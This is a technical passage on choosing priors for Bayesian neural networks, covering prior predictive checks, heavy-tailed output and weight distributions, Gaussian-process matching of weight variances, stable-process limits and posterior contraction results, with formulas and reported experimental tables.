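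Moving the weights along a flat direction is harmless on inputs like the training data, but it may change predictions on other inputs. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the HMC networks of Izmailov and colleagues reached 89.6% accuracy, and an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks reached 88.5%. On images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, HMC fell to 70.9%, while the ensemble reached 77.0%. One plausible reason is that weights that made no difference during training kept random values from the prior, and those values affected predictions on the corrupted images.

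## Checking what functions the prior produces

A Bayesian neural network's posterior stays close to its prior in many directions in weight space, so the network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs depend heavily on which functions are likely under the prior. The prior's variances don't show what these functions look like, but sampling some takes only a few minutes because it requires no training. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check.

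### Running the check

1. Collect a few hundred real inputs, preprocessed exactly as for training. Random noise is a poor substitute, because real images resemble one another far more than noise images do. In regression, add some inputs from outside the range of the training data.
2. Draw at least 200 weight vectors from the prior, run each network on all the inputs, and store the raw outputs. In classification these are the scores that go into the softmax, the function that turns scores into class probabilities.
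3. For output size, compute the standard deviation over draws at each input and compare it with the spread of plausible targets.
4. For class probabilities, average each network's probabilities over all the inputs, and look at the networks one at a time. The average over networks is useless, because the prior treats the classes alike and the average is therefore uniform however bad the prior is.
5. For variation across inputs, compute the variance of each network's output over the inputs, average it over networks, and divide by the total variance over networks and inputs. The result is about one minus the average correlation between outputs at different inputs.
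6. For smoothness, move from one input to another in 50 equal steps and record how far the output changes at each step.

If the outputs at two inputs have correlation $\rho$, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ times that of a single output. For inputs 60 degrees apart in a wide ReLU network with He's variances, this factor falls from 0.72 after three hidden layers to about 0.15 after fifty, so the outputs differ less as depth increases. In tanh networks in the chaotic phase, nearby signals instead move apart with depth. With $\chi = 1.5$, ten layers multiply the squared distance between them by 58, so small steps between inputs produce large, erratic changes in the output.

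| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs far larger or smaller than plausible targets | the product of the layer variances | the last layer's variance |
| Near-certain predictions, with different classes for different inputs | scores too large | reduce the last layer's variance |
| The same top class for almost every input | inputs too correlated by the last layer | fewer layers, smaller bias variances |
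| Near-uniform probabilities on every input | scores too small, possibly also too correlated | raise the last layer's variance, then check the top class |
| Unrelated outputs at neighbouring inputs | chaotic phase | reduce the weight variances |
| A few networks with enormous outputs | too much depth for the width, or one narrow layer | widen the network |

People often confuse large scores with scores that are highly correlated across inputs, because both can make a network look certain of one class. With two classes and a standard deviation of 10 for each score, about three quarters of predictions give one class a probability above 0.99, compared with 0.1% at a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant never changes which class scores highest. In a wide network, the same class scores highest at two inputs with probability $1 - \arccos(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$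 is the correlation between the scores at those inputs. For the ReLU example, this probability is 76% after three layers, 85% after ten and about 95% after fifty.

### The ResNet experiment

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the weights of a 20-layer residual network from a standard Gaussian prior and computed its predictions on the CIFAR-10 training images. Each sampled network put most of its probability on the same few classes for all the images. The average over 100 networks was close to uniform, because the prior is symmetric between classes. They concluded that the standard Gaussian is a poor prior for this network, and raised it as one possible cause of the cold posterior effect.

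Changing to He's variances did not help. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the unit-variance biases and shrank their standard deviation to one millionth, but the networks still favoured the same classes for every image. They met a related problem when they generated artificial data from a network with five inputs, ten units per layer and three classes. With a standard deviation of 1, the network assigned everything to one class. With 0.05, the classes were better balanced but hardly depended on the input. They settled on He's variances for the weights and a standard deviation of 0.05 for the biases.

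Wilson and Izmailov attribute this collapse onto a few classes to the prior's scale. They found that sampled networks spread their probability over the classes when the prior standard deviation was 0.24, which corresponds to ordinary weight decay. This is weak evidence, because small scores give near-uniform probabilities on every image whether or not the network distinguishes between images. The scale explanation also fits badly with the experiment on He's variances, where networks still collapsed onto a few classes. For a 3×3 convolution with at least 16 input channels, He's variance is at most 2/144 = 0.014, which is below 0.24² = 0.058. The two groups used different variants of the residual network, which may explain part of the discrepancy. High correlation between images is the more likely cause, and comparing the top class across images would test for it directly.

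A prior that fails this check can still lead to good predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found no strong evidence in their HMC runs that standard Gaussian priors are particularly bad, and 40,960 training images can correct much of the prior's error. The prior matters more when there are few data or when the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

### Why the outputs have heavy tails

The kernel theory for wide networks predicts Gaussian outputs, but sampling from a real network's prior often produces a few outputs that are much too large for a Gaussian, even though every weight is Gaussian.

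In a network without biases, the output for a fixed input is the sum of the last hidden layer's values $h$, each multiplied by an independent Gaussian weight. Given $h$, the output is therefore Gaussian with variance $v\lVert h\rVert^2$, where $v$ is the variance of the output weights. But $\lVert h\rVert^2$ depends on the earlier weights, so it differs from draw to draw. The output therefore follows a scale mixture, a Gaussian whose variance is itself random, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same overall variance.

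Kurtosis measures the effect of a random variance. For a zero-mean variable, it is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. If a Gaussian's variance is instead 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the overall variance is 1 and the kurtosis is 3 × (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 3.75.

For a ReLU network with $H$ hidden layers of $n$ units, the calculation goes layer by layer. Given the previous layer, the weighted sums in a layer are independent Gaussians with a common variance $s$. The ReLU keeps each one with probability one half, so a unit's output $h$ satisfies

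$$E[h^2] = \frac{s}{2}, \qquad E[h^4] = \frac{3s^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(h^2) = \frac{3s^2}{2} - \frac{s^2}{4} = \frac{5s^2}{4}.$$

Summing over $n$ units gives $\lVert h\rVert^2$ a mean of $ns/2$ and a variance of $5ns^2/4$, so its variance is $5/n$ times its squared mean. Each layer therefore multiplies the ratio $E[\lVert h\rVert^4]/E[\lVert h\rVert^2]^2$ by $1 + 5/n$. The ratio starts at 1, because the input is fixed. Given the last hidden layer, the output's fourth moment is three times its squared variance, so

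$$\text{kurtosis} = 3\left(1 + \frac{5}{n}\right)^{H}.$$

| Width | 1 hidden layer | 3 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 173 |
| 100 | 3.15 | 3.47 | 4.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.02 | 3.05 | 3.15 |

The weight variances cancel, so the formula holds for He's rule and for any other choice of one variance per layer, and so changing the variances of a ReLU network without biases cannot make its outputs more Gaussian. If the layers have different widths, each contributes its own factor, and one narrow layer is enough to produce heavy tails. Hidden layers of 100, 2 and 100 units give a kurtosis of 11.6, compared with 3.47 for three layers of 100.

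Heavy tails also make the check noisier. With $S$ draws, the estimated output variance has a relative error of about $\sqrt{(\text{kurtosis} - 1)/S}$. Reducing this error to 10% takes 200 draws for a Gaussian output, about 900 for three layers of 10 units, and about 17,000 for ten such layers. Recording the median absolute output also helps, because it is 0.67 standard deviations for a Gaussian and less when a few draws dominate the variance.

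The outputs of a multi-class network share the last hidden layer, so they share its random scale. With three hidden layers of 10 units, the squares of two class scores have a correlation of 0.26, although the scores themselves are uncorrelated. Some sampled networks therefore give the classes nearly equal probabilities for an input, while others give one class almost all the probability, even if the average size of the scores is reasonable.

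### How far the tails extend

In *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019) proved that in layer $\ell$ of a network with ReLU-like units, the probability of a value larger than $x$ falls roughly as $\exp(-x^{2/\ell})$, up to constants. The tail is Gaussian in the first layer and exponential in the second. For the output of a network with three hidden layers, which is layer four, it is $\exp(-\sqrt{x})$. The exponent depends only on depth, while the width determines how far out the slow decay begins. With 1,000 units, a sample of a few hundred draws will rarely reach far enough to show it.

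Bounded units such as tanh are an exception, because $\lVert h\rVert^2$ cannot exceed $n$. Vladimirova and colleagues also state that normalisation layers leave the tail exponent unchanged. That cannot be right for layer normalisation placed directly before the output weights, because it fixes the sum of squared signals, and the randomness of that sum makes the tails heavy.

Two 2021 papers, *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan) and *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues), independently derived the full distribution of the output at a single input. Both start with linear networks, which have no activation function. The output of a linear network with one hidden layer of $n$ units has the same distribution as a sum of $n/2$ independent Laplace variables.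 With two hidden units, the output therefore has exactly a Laplace distribution, which puts about one draw in 1,200 more than five standard deviations from zero, compared with one in 1.7 million for a Gaussian. Deeper linear networks need a more general function, the Meijer G-function, but the calculation is still exact.

At a given input, each unit of a ReLU network is active with probability one half, so the network behaves like a linear network with a random number of units in each layer. Its output distribution is a mixture over those numbers, plus some probability of exactly zero because every unit in a layer may be inactive. With three hidden layers, a third of networks output zero if each layer has 3 units, and 0.3% do if each has 10.

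Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan used the exact result to test a common approximation, which adds corrections in powers of 1/width to the Gaussian limit. The approximate density has Gaussian tails no matter how many corrections are added, so it describes the typical outputs of a wide network but not the rare ones.

Noci and colleagues studied networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width. If the ratio of depth to width is $\gamma$, the moments of the output approach those of $XY$, where $X$ is a standard Gaussian and $\log Y$ is Gaussian with mean $-5\gamma/4$ and variance $5\gamma/4$. The kurtosis is $3e^{5\gamma}$. They found that this formula closely matched 10,000 draws from networks of width 100 and depth up to 50. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the median of $Y$ is 0.54, so half of all networks have an output scale of at most about 0.54 times the overall standard deviation. The output becomes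 Gaussian when depth grows more slowly than width, and its higher moments diverge when depth grows faster.

*Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) extends the scale-mixture view to explain how a wide network produces a very unlikely output. It uses large-deviation theory, which describes the rate at which the probability of a rare event shrinks as the width grows. A large output can come from unusually large output weights, unusually large hidden-layer activations, or both, and the most probable combination determines this rate.

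A linear network with $n$ hidden units of variance 1 and output weights of variance $1/n$ illustrates the calculation. To leading order, the probability of an output $y\sqrt n$ is $e^{-nI(y)}$, where

$$I(y) = \min_s\left[\frac{y^2}{2s} + \frac{s - 1 - \log s}{2}\right].$$

Here $s$ is the average squared value of the hidden units, the first term measures the improbability of large output weights, and the second measures the improbability of an unusual hidden layer. For $y = 1$ the minimum is $I = 0.377$, at $s = 1.62$, whereas a Gaussian output would have $I = 0.5$. With 100 units, an output ten standard deviations from zero is about 200,000 times more likely than the Gaussian limit implies, and it usually comes from a hidden layer with 1.62 times the normal variance.

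Papagiannouli and colleagues tested the theory on networks with one hidden layer of 32 to 256 units, using ten million draws at each width. The observed tail probabilities moved towards the predicted rate as the width grew. A network of ordinary width can therefore change its kernel to some extent, unlike an infinitely wide one, but the evidence so far comes from shallow networks with one-dimensional inputs.

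Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the tails are too light. They write the ReLU prior as a scale mixture whose random variance is a product of gamma-distributed factors, one for each hidden layer. They then use it as the prior for a vector $\theta$ of $p$ unknown means, each observed once with noise of variance 1. Using the observations as the estimate gives an expected squared error of $p$ for every $\theta$. No estimator has a smaller worst-case error, so an estimator whose worst-case error is $p$ is called minimax.

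Light-tailed priors fail this test because they shrink large signals too much. With five means and a Gaussian prior of variance 1, the Bayes estimate halves the observations. If the true vector has length 10, the expected squared error is 100/4 + 5/4 = 26.25 instead of 5. Coulson and Wells prove that a ReLU network prior with fixed variances also fails, because its tails decay exponentially in a power of the distance, while minimaxity requires something closer to a power law. A suitable prior on the overall output variance fixes this when $p$ is at least five. The network's input never changes in this problem, so the result has no direct bearing on how well a network generalises. It does suggest that a modeller who is unsure of the output scale should put a distribution on it rather than rely on the mildly heavy tails that come with finite width.

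### Tuning the variances to match a Gaussian process

When a check fails, the modeller knows to change the prior but not which variances to use. One remedy is to describe the desired functions with a Gaussian process and adjust the weight variances until the network's functions resemble samples from it. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) turned this into a practical method in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*.

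Their main example uses tanh networks with unit variances for the biases and the scaled weights. As depth increases from two to four to eight layers, the sampled functions flatten until they are nearly horizontal lines. The order-and-chaos theory predicts this because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so with $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ the factor $\chi$ is always below 1 and the network is in the ordered phase.

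The target is usually a Gaussian process with the kernel $\alpha^2\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/l^2)$, which produces smooth functions. The amplitude $\alpha$ sets their size, and the lengthscale $l$ sets how quickly they vary. A modeller can form a view about these two quantities more easily than about the weight variance in, say, the third layer. Tran and colleagues mostly put broad distributions on $\alpha$ and $l$ instead of fixing them.

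The distance between the two priors is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For vectors of function values it equals

$$W_1 = \max_c\; \Big(E\big[c(f_{\text{GP}})\big] - E\big[c(f_{\text{net}})\big]\Big),$$

where $c$ ranges over functions whose slope never exceeds 1. For two zero-mean Gaussians with standard deviations 1 and 2, the best $c$ is the absolute value (up to sign) and the distance is 0.80. In general another small network plays the part of $c$. The method repeats these steps:

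1. Pick a set of measurement inputs. For the tabular datasets, Tran and colleagues used 100 points, 70% from the training inputs and 30% drawn uniformly from the input range.
2. Draw 128 functions from the Gaussian process and 128 from the network's prior, and evaluate them at those points.
3. Train $c$ to separate the two sets of functions, typically for 200 steps, with a penalty that keeps its slope close to 1.
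4. Take one gradient step on the prior's standard deviations, one for the weights and one for the biases of each layer, to reduce the estimated distance.

Once the distance stops falling, the variances are final and ordinary posterior sampling begins. The procedure uses training inputs but no targets.

Tran and colleagues sampled the posteriors with SG-MCMC and compared priors on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. In the rows for random variances, each layer's variance has an inverse-gamma distribution, and tuning adjusts that distribution's parameters.

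| Test accuracy (%) | LeNet-5 | 20-layer ResNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 74.7 | 85.3 | 81.5 |
| Tuned Gaussian | 75.2 | 86.9 | 83.3 |
| Random variances | 75.2 | 87.3 | 86.0 |
| Tuned random variances | 76.5 | 88.2 | 87.0 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 71.1 | 87.8 | 82.0 |

Tuning raised accuracy in every case, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. On VGG-16, however, replacing the fixed variances with random ones raised it by 4.6 points without any tuning, so much of the best prior's advantage comes from its random scales rather than the Gaussian process.

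The tuned random-variance prior also beat the ensemble at every level of image corruption on the residual network, the setting where the HMC runs of Izmailov and colleagues had done worse than an ensemble. This is some evidence that better prior functions help on unfamiliar inputs, although the two studies used different samplers and priors. Tran and colleagues repeated five small regression problems with HMC on the full data, and the tuned Gaussian had a lower average error than the standard one on all five, so the improvement is unlikely to be an artefact of SG-MCMC. The benefit was less reliable with eight hidden layers, where the tuned Gaussian had a slightly worse test log likelihood than the standard one on three of eight regression datasets.

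The method's main advantage over a search on held-out data is that it needs less computation. For a network with one hidden layer and four variances to choose, Tran and colleagues tried nine values of each, or 6,561 combinations. The search occupied 512 processor cores for more than a day and found variances only marginally better than the tuned ones, which a four-core laptop could compute. The computation needed to draw from the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurement points but does not depend directly on dataset size. Tuning with a Laplace approximation to the evidence also takes little computation, but it gave worse predictions than the Gaussian process match when both used the same sampler.

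In a ReLU network without biases, the layer variances affect only the overall scale of the functions, so tuning them cannot change the functions' smoothness. Tuning also cannot remove heavy tails in a narrow network. Tran and colleagues also tried a more flexible distribution over weights, a normalising flow, which transforms Gaussian draws through a series of invertible functions. It matched the Gaussian process more closely, but its number of parameters grows with the number of weights in the network, and they used it only for small fully connected networks. They acknowledge that the Gaussian process target is a heuristic, with no theory showing that it should predict better.

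For MAP training, the tuned variances also work as weight decay constants. They clearly outperformed the standard Gaussian on tabular classification, but no prior was clearly best on image networks.

### The ridgelet prior and priors on functions

The ridgelet prior of Matsubara and colleagues (2021) also aims to match a chosen Gaussian process, but it uses a formula, whereas Tran and colleagues use a search. The method approximates the Gaussian process's covariance with the ridgelet transform, which expresses a function as a weighted combination of hidden units. In a network with one hidden layer whose units $h(x)$ are fixed, output weights with covariance matrix $C$ give the kernel $h(x)^\top C\,h(x')$. A suitable $C$ can reproduce many kernels that independent weights cannot. The resulting prior has correlated weights, so it is harder to store and to sample from in a large network.

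Other methods place a Gaussian process prior directly on the network's outputs instead of putting a prior on its weights. Functional variational inference, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2019, fits a distribution over networks while penalising its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Gaussian process. This divergence is hard to use because it includes the entropy of the network's output distribution, which has no formula and is hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions. When Tran and colleagues used the same divergence to tune weight priors to match a Gaussian process, the match improved for a few iterations and then got worse, while using the Wasserstein distance improved it steadily.

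The divergence can be infinite even if the estimates are perfect. The 13-parameter network from the background section, evaluated at 14 inputs, can only produce output vectors on a surface of at most 13 dimensions. A Gaussian process with a non-degenerate kernel has zero probability of landing on that surface, so the divergence between the two is infinite. Practical methods avoid this by comparing functions at a limited set of inputs, but the result then depends on which inputs the modeller picks. The Wasserstein distance stays finite because it measures how far the probability has to move, but it also ignores how the functions behave away from the measurement points. Whichever method sets the prior, the modeller should repeat the predictive check on inputs not used for tuning.

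## Choosing heavier tails

A heavier-tailed prior lets a few connections in a layer be far stronger than the rest, even when all the weights are independent. The tails also determine whether individual hidden units still affect the output noticeably in a very wide network.

### The densities

For a weight $w$ and a scale $s$, the usual candidates are

$$\text{Laplace:}\quad \frac{1}{2s}\,e^{-|w|/s}, \qquad\qquad \text{Cauchy:}\quad \frac{1}{\pi s\,(1 + w^2/s^2)},$$

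$$\text{Student-t:}\quad \frac{\Gamma\big(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\big)}{\Gamma\big(\frac{\nu}{2}\big)\sqrt{\nu\pi}\,s}\left(1+\frac{w^2}{\nu s^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2},$$

$$\alpha\text{-stable:}\quad \frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^\infty \cos(wt)\,e^{-(st)^\alpha}\,dt, \qquad 0<\alpha\le 2.$$

The tails of the Student-t distribution get heavier as its degrees of freedom, $\nu$, fall. The Cauchy distribution is the Student-t with $\nu = 1$ and also the stable distribution with $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 2$ the stable distribution is a Gaussian with variance $2s^2$, where $s$ is the scale. *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) notes that for smaller $\alpha$ the stable density falls off as a power law, $|w|^{-\alpha-1}$.

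The table shows how often a weight falls more than five scale units from zero under each prior. The third column gives the expected number of such weights between two layers of 100 units.

| Prior | Chance of a weight beyond $5s$ | Expected number among 10,000 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 in 1.7 million | 0.006 | $s^2$ |
| Laplace | 1 in 148 | 67 | $2s^2$ |
| Student-t, $\nu=3$ | 1 in 65 | 154 | $3s^2$ |
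| Stable, $\alpha=1.5$ | 1 in 24 | 413 | infinite |
| Cauchy | 1 in 8 | 1,257 | infinite |

Part of the difference arises because $s$ is not the standard deviation in every family. With three degrees of freedom, the Student-t has a 1 in 65 chance of producing a weight more than five scale units from zero, but only a 1 in 310 chance of producing one more than five standard deviations from zero. A fair comparison between families should therefore match their variances. To match He's variance of 2/fan-in, the Laplace needs $s^2 = 1/\text{fan-in}$ and the Student-t with three degrees of freedom needs $s^2 = 2/(3 \times \text{fan-in})$.

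Heavy tails also change how much the prior shrinks weights that the data support. The pull towards zero on a weight $w$ is the slope of minus the log density. It is $w/s^2$ for a Gaussian, which grows with the weight, and $1/s$ for a Laplace, which stays constant. For a Student-t it is $(\nu+1)w/(\nu s^2 + w^2)$, which approaches zero for large weights. If $s = 1$ and the only evidence about a weight is one measurement of 1 with noise variance 1, the most probable weight is 0.5 under the Gaussian, 0 under the Laplace and 0.44 under the Student-t with $\nu = 3$. If the measurement is 10, the three values are 5, 9 and 9.6. The Student-t shrinks small weights about as much as the Gaussian does but barely changes large ones.

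### Finite variance still gives a Gaussian process

The Laplace distribution and the Student-t distribution with more than two degrees of freedom have finite variance, so the Gaussian process limit still holds. Beyond the first layer, their heavy tails matter only at finite width.

Networks of ordinary width may be far from the Gaussian limit. A sum of 100 Student-t weights with $\nu = 3$ is over five standard deviations from zero in more than 1 in 3,000 draws, hundreds of times as often as a sum of Gaussian weights, because one very large weight can push it that far.

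### Infinite variance does not

The characteristic function of a random variable $w$ is the average of $e^{itw}$. For independent variables, the characteristic function of the sum is the product of the individual ones. A Cauchy weight has characteristic function $e^{-s|t|}$, so the mean of $n$ Cauchy weights has

$$\left(e^{-s|t|/n}\right)^n = e^{-s|t|}.$$

The mean of a million Cauchy draws is as spread out as a single draw. For a general stable distribution, the sum of $n$ weights of scale $s$ has scale $n^{1/\alpha}s$, so the weights must be divided by $n^{1/\alpha}$ to keep the output's scale constant as the layer widens. With 1,000 units, the divisor is about 32 for Gaussian weights, 100 for $\alpha = 1.5$ and 1,000 for Cauchy weights.

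Individual units keep their influence under this scaling. Among 10,000 Cauchy weights, the largest is typically about $9{,}200s$, and the typical size of their sum is $10{,}000s$. Among 10,000 Gaussian weights, the largest is about $4s$, and the sum has standard deviation $100s$. With a million weights, the largest Gaussian weight falls from 4% to 0.5% of the sum's standard deviation, while the largest Cauchy weight is still about 90% of the sum's typical size.

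Neal worked out the first results for stable weights in networks with one hidden layer. Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, extended them to deep networks whose layers all widen together. The outputs at any finite set of inputs converge to a multivariate stable distribution, and the limit is called a stable process. At a single input, the scale of layer $\ell$ follows the recursion

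$$\sigma_1^\alpha = \sigma_b^\alpha + \sigma_w^\alpha\sum_j |x_j|^\alpha, \qquad \sigma_\ell^\alpha = \sigma_b^\alpha + \sigma_w^\alpha\,E\big[|\phi(f_{\ell-1})|^\alpha\big],$$

where $f_{\ell-1}$ is a stable variable with scale $\sigma_{\ell-1}$. Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives back the recursion for Gaussian networks. With Cauchy weights, the first layer responds to the sum of the absolute inputs instead of their Euclidean length, so this prior also gives up rotation invariance.

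Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2021), in *Deep Stable neural networks*, gave a rigorous proof of the stable limit and the first rates of convergence. *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) proved a similar limit. The theorem of Favaro and colleagues requires an activation function that grows more slowly than its input, so it covers tanh but not ReLU. With ReLU units the expectation in the recursion is infinite, because a stable variable has no finite moment of order $\alpha$. A deep ReLU network with Cauchy weights therefore has no stable limit under the standard $1/n$ scaling.

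### What a stable limit means for features

A Cauchy weight has the same distribution as a Gaussian weight with a random variance $v_j$. If the variances and the hidden units are fixed, the output of a network with one hidden layer and $n$ units is a Gaussian process with kernel

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,h_j(x)\,h_j(x').$$

If the variances $v_j$ had a finite mean, the corresponding sum (with $1/n$ in front) would converge to a fixed kernel as the layer widened. For Cauchy weights the mean is infinite, so a few units dominate the sum at any width. The kernel therefore stays random, and the data can still determine which units dominate. Neal saw this advantage in stable weights, which, as Favaro and colleagues put it, can represent "hidden features".

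However, independent heavy-tailed weights do not let tasks share features, because a large weight from a hidden unit to one output gives no information about its weights to the other outputs. In the theorem of Favaro and colleagues, the outputs of the limiting network are independent, as in the Gaussian case.

Stable priors also produce rougher functions. A tanh unit with an input weight of 50 changes from −0.96 to 0.96 over a distance of 0.08, so it is nearly a step. To show the effect of heavier tails, Favaro and colleagues drew functions from networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 tanh units at $\alpha$ = 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. They also cite work on reconstructing images with sharp edges, where the jumps made stable networks a better prior. A stable process is much harder to use for prediction than a Gaussian process. Its recursion must track a distribution over patterns of activation,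 and the 2020 paper only sketches a Monte Carlo approximation. In practice, people who want this prior sample the weights of a finite network.

### Tails of trained weights

*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* based its candidate priors on the weights of networks trained by SGD with no weight penalty, so that no Gaussian prior would influence the result. On MNIST, the weights of a fully connected network with 100 ReLU units per hidden layer were clearly heavier-tailed than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. The same was true of a convolutional network with two layers of 64 channels.

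The team fitted a Student-t distribution to the weights in each layer of a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The fitted degrees of freedom were small in the early layers and much larger in the later ones, whose weights were close to Gaussian. They tentatively suggest that early filters respond to small patches, with a few large weights inside the patch and many near zero outside it, while later filters cover larger regions, so their weights differ less in this way.

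SGD itself may also cause heavy-tailed weights. Gurbuzbalaban, Simsekli and Zhu linked such weights to the randomness of SGD in 2020, in work that Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues cite. The mechanism appears in a model with one weight and batches of one example. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by $1 - \eta h$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $h$ is the curvature of the loss on the chosen example, then adds noise. If $h$ is 1 or 5 with equal probability and $\eta = 0.5$, the factor is 0.5 or −1.5. The distance shrinks on average on a logarithmic scale, but a run of high-curvature examples can make it several times larger.

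In this model the chance of a distance larger than $x$ falls as $x^{-\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ solves

$$E\big[|1-\eta h|^\kappa\big] = 1.$$

A step size of 0.5 gives $\kappa = 1$, the tail exponent of the Cauchy distribution. At 0.45, $\kappa$ is about 2.6, and at 0.4 or below the power-law tail disappears because no step enlarges the distance. If this mechanism explains the histograms, their shape depends more on the step size and batch size than on the task, and they are a poor reason to choose a heavy-tailed prior. Retraining with smaller steps or larger batches would help distinguish the two explanations.

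According to *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026), the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ for a layer's weight matrix $W$ follow a known, bounded distribution under standard initialisers and often become heavy-tailed after training. Dependence alone can produce such a spectrum from weights that each look Gaussian, so it does not support independent heavy-tailed priors.

### Heavy-tailed priors in Bayesian networks

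Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues then compared Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t priors ($\nu = 3$) in Bayesian networks, with variances set by He's rule. They sampled with SG-MCMC, running five chains for every combination of prior, network, dataset and temperature. Each chain ran for 60 cycles of 45 epochs (passes through the training data), and in each cycle the step size started high and decayed to zero. They kept a sample after each of the last five epochs of a cycle and discarded the first 50 of the resulting 300 samples. The main experiments took about 10,000 GPU hours.

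| Network and data | Error and log likelihood with heavy tails | Cold posterior effect with heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and FashionMNIST | better than Gaussian, except Student-t on MNIST at low temperatures | gone or reversed |
| Convolutional, MNIST and FashionMNIST | similar at $T=1$, worse when cooled | none |
| 20-layer residual, CIFAR-10 | worse than Gaussian | reduced |

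FashionMNIST contains small clothing images in the same format as MNIST. The advantage for fully connected networks persisted when the prior variances were four times larger or smaller, when the networks had two to four layers, and when sigmoid or tanh units replaced ReLU. Temperatures above 1 made every prior perform worse, so $T = 1$ was about the best for the heavy-tailed ones.

Heavy-tailed priors removed the cold posterior effect in both fully connected and convolutional networks, but for different reasons. In fully connected networks, they improved the ordinary posterior at $T = 1$, which suggests that the Gaussian prior was at fault. In convolutional networks, all the priors performed about equally at $T = 1$, but cooling helped the Gaussian and harmed the heavy-tailed priors, so the effect disappeared without any gain in accuracy. For residual networks, a Gaussian prior with correlated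 weights did better than any heavy-tailed one.

Heavy-tailed priors did not reliably improve uncertainty estimates either. In fully connected networks, they worsened calibration on MNIST and improved it on FashionMNIST. They flagged unfamiliar images about as well as the Gaussian prior on MNIST, but less well on FashionMNIST.

The improvement in fully connected networks is consistent with the wide limit, even though both heavy-tailed priors have finite variance. The hidden layers had only 100 units, and the distribution of the first layer's weights matters at any width. The benefit might shrink in much wider networks.

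The team also tested the priors on nine small regression datasets. The Student-t had the lowest error on four, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two, usually by small margins. The sampling chains for these datasets had not converged. Their $\hat R$ statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1, was between 1.5 and 2.5. Mean-field variational inference on the residual network gave nearly the same poor results for every prior, probably because it approximates the posterior too crudely for the prior to matter.

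### Theory: adapting to an unknown function

The difficulty of a regression problem depends on the smoothness $\beta$ of the true function, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. With $n$ examples and $d$ inputs, the best possible squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. Reaching this rate usually requires a network whose size depends on $\beta$, which nobody knows in advance. Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, proved that a heavy-tailed prior reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, even when $\beta$ is unknown.

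Their ReLU network is deliberately too large, with about $\sqrt n$ units per layer and a little more than $\log n$ layers. Each weight is drawn from a Cauchy or similar distribution and multiplied by the same tiny scale, slightly smaller than $e^{-(\log n)^2}$. For 1,000 examples this scale is about $2\times10^{-21}$. The prior puts most weights extremely close to zero, but a weight of size 1 adds only about 49 to the negative log prior density. Under a Gaussian with the same scale it would add about $10^{41}$, far too much for the data to outweigh.

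Each weight that the network really uses thus has a cost of roughly $(\log n)^2$, whatever its size within reason, and unused weights cost almost nothing. A network that uses $N$ weights can approximate the function with squared error of about $N^{-2\beta/d}$, which adds about $nN^{-2\beta/d}$ to the misfit. Ignoring logarithms, the posterior balances the two costs where

$$N \approx nN^{-2\beta/d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \approx n^{d/(2\beta+d)},$$

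and the squared error $N/n$ has the best possible rate. With one input and 10,000 examples, this is about 22 weights for $\beta = 1$ and 6 for $\beta = 2$. The posterior finds the right number without a prior on the network's size and without setting any weight exactly to zero.

The result also covers compositions of simpler functions. Suppose a function of 100 inputs is a composition of functions with $\beta = 1$ that each depend on two variables. The error rate is then $n^{-1/2}$ instead of $n^{-2/102}$. With 10,000 examples, that is 0.01 instead of 0.83, ignoring constants and logarithms. Again, the prior can be chosen without knowing the structure. Castillo and Egels prove the same rates for a mean-field variational approximation with heavy-tailed factors, provided the prior has finite variance, which rules out the Cauchy.

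Most of the theorems concern a fractional posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power below 1. This makes the data count for less, whereas cold posteriors make them count for more. Castillo and Egels cover the ordinary posterior only by adding a specially chosen prior on the noise variance. They ran no simulations, and the tiny scales would be awkward in practice. Heavy tails are also not the only option, since *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (2026) constructs uniform and Gaussian weight priors that put enough probability near a good network to meet the same criterion. It also points out that the scales and architecture of Castillo and Egels depend on the sample size.

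### A test of tail weight

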